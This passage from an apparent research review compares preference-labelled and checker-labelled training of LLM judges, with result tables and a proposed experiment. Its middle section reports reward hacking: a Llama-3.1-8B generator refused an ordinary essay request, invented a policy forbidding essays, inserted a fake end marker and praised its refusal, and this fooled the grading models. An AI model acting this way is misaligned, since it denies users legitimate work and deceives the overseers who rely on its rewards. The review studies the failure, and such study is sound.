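| Qwen2.5-7B after supervised training | 31.6% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 39.8% | 39.6% |
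| OctoThinker-8B, built on Llama-3.1 | 26.4% | 27.4% |

The main result is the 3-point gain in the first row, most of which comes from small competitions such as AIME. The other three rows show little or no gain. URPO also changed two things at once, training the model to judge preferences and having it score its own responses.

Lu and colleagues varied the mix of training data for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. Tripling the share of preference data hardly changed the mathematics average (35.7% to 35.8%). They give no mathematics score for a version without preference data, which would have shown more directly whether judging preferences helped the model solve problems.

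Preference data greatly improved judging. On RewardBench, a test made of preference pairs, the model scored 62.4% without preference data and 85.2% with equal parts preference data and checkable problems. A judge trained on preference data alone scored 83.6%. Lu and colleagues conclude that practice at solving problems improves judging, but their other results weaken this conclusion. A version trained on preference data and open-ended requests, without checkable problems, scored 84.7%, so most of the advantage over the preference-only judge appeared without that practice. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, where the practice should have helped most, the preference-only judge scored 86.8%, compared with 84.9% for the model trained on both preference data and checkable problems.

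### When a generator trains against a preference judge

Preference judges are most often used to reward a generator. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Yale and Meta studied how well this works when answers can't be checked. They used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b instead of human annotators to score responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three generators for up to 1,200 steps with rewards from these judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the results.

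Some judges output a score without reasoning. The generators learned to get nearly the maximum score from these judges, while the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the generators rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but even the one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it.

Other judges first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning. Generators trained against these judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, even though their responses were poor. When asked for an essay of at least 350 words about habits worth changing, a Llama-3.1-8B generator refused. It claimed that the platform's policy forbade essays, added a fake end-of-response marker, praised its own refusal and made up a policy to justify it. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of its responses and found this strategy in all of them. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's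 instructions to warn against the strategy, but the strategy still worked.

The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses in the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2. This generator beat the baseline there about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The generators built on Qwen models did not do as well.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of responses did not predict any of these results. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

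| Judge | Agreement | What the generators learned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | To exploit the judge |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with scoring guidelines from gpt-oss-120b | 89.7 | To exploit the judge |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | To exploit the judge |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, imitation then reinforcement learning | 89.3 | To score well with gpt-oss-120b too, in at least one case by deceiving it |

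*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a follow-up to *J1*, found that a reasoning judge gives better rewards if it trains on responses from the generator it will reward. The judge then sees the kinds of responses the generator currently produces, but this training can't correct the judge if the source of the labels is also fooled, as gpt-oss-120b was.

A checker would be much harder to fool in this way. If a generator refuses to count the divisors of 60 and praises itself for refusing, it gives no final answer and earns no reward. This protection lasts only while the checker supplies the rewards. A judge trained on outcome labels can also have flaws that a generator learns to exploit, though Liu and colleagues didn't test such a judge. On checkable tasks, developers can detect this exploitation by running the checker on a sample of the generator's answers, but with essays someone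 has to read the sample.

### Changing only the labels

None of these studies trains the same judge twice on the same pairs, changing only the source of the labels. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, judge-only training on preference labels produced a gain of 3.0 points, about nine tenths of the gain from generation training. In the second-order rollout experiments, judge-only training on outcome labels produced larger gains of 5.1 to 8.4 points, but these were less than half of the gains from generation training. The fractions differ mainly because generation training helped much more in the second-order rollout experiments. The tasks and models also differ, so neither the point gains nor the fractions show which labels are more effective.

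Nechnech and colleagues changed only the source of the labels, but they trained a generator, and their model-made labels predicted whether code would pass rather than which program was better.

A direct experiment could use pairs of answers to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong. Annotators without the answer key would choose the better answer in each pair. One copy of a model would train on their choices and another on the checker's labels, with the same algorithm and number of steps. If the annotators choose the right answer in 80% of pairs, the two copies receive different labels for only 20%. If those errors are random, the training signal J would be 0.6, so the copy trained on the annotators' choices should learn more slowly but in the same direction.

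A third copy could train on the checker's labels with 20% of them reversed at random. If the copy trained on preferences did worse than this third copy, the annotators' errors would probably follow a pattern that the judge had learned, such as favouring longer or more confident answers. If the preference-trained copy did better, the errors might fall mostly on pairs that are hard to tell apart, where a wrong label does less damage. Testing all three copies on new problems, with no judging step, would show whether the source of the labels matters for transfer. However, the experiment would work only on checkable tasks, and preference labels are used mainly to train on tasks that can't be checked.
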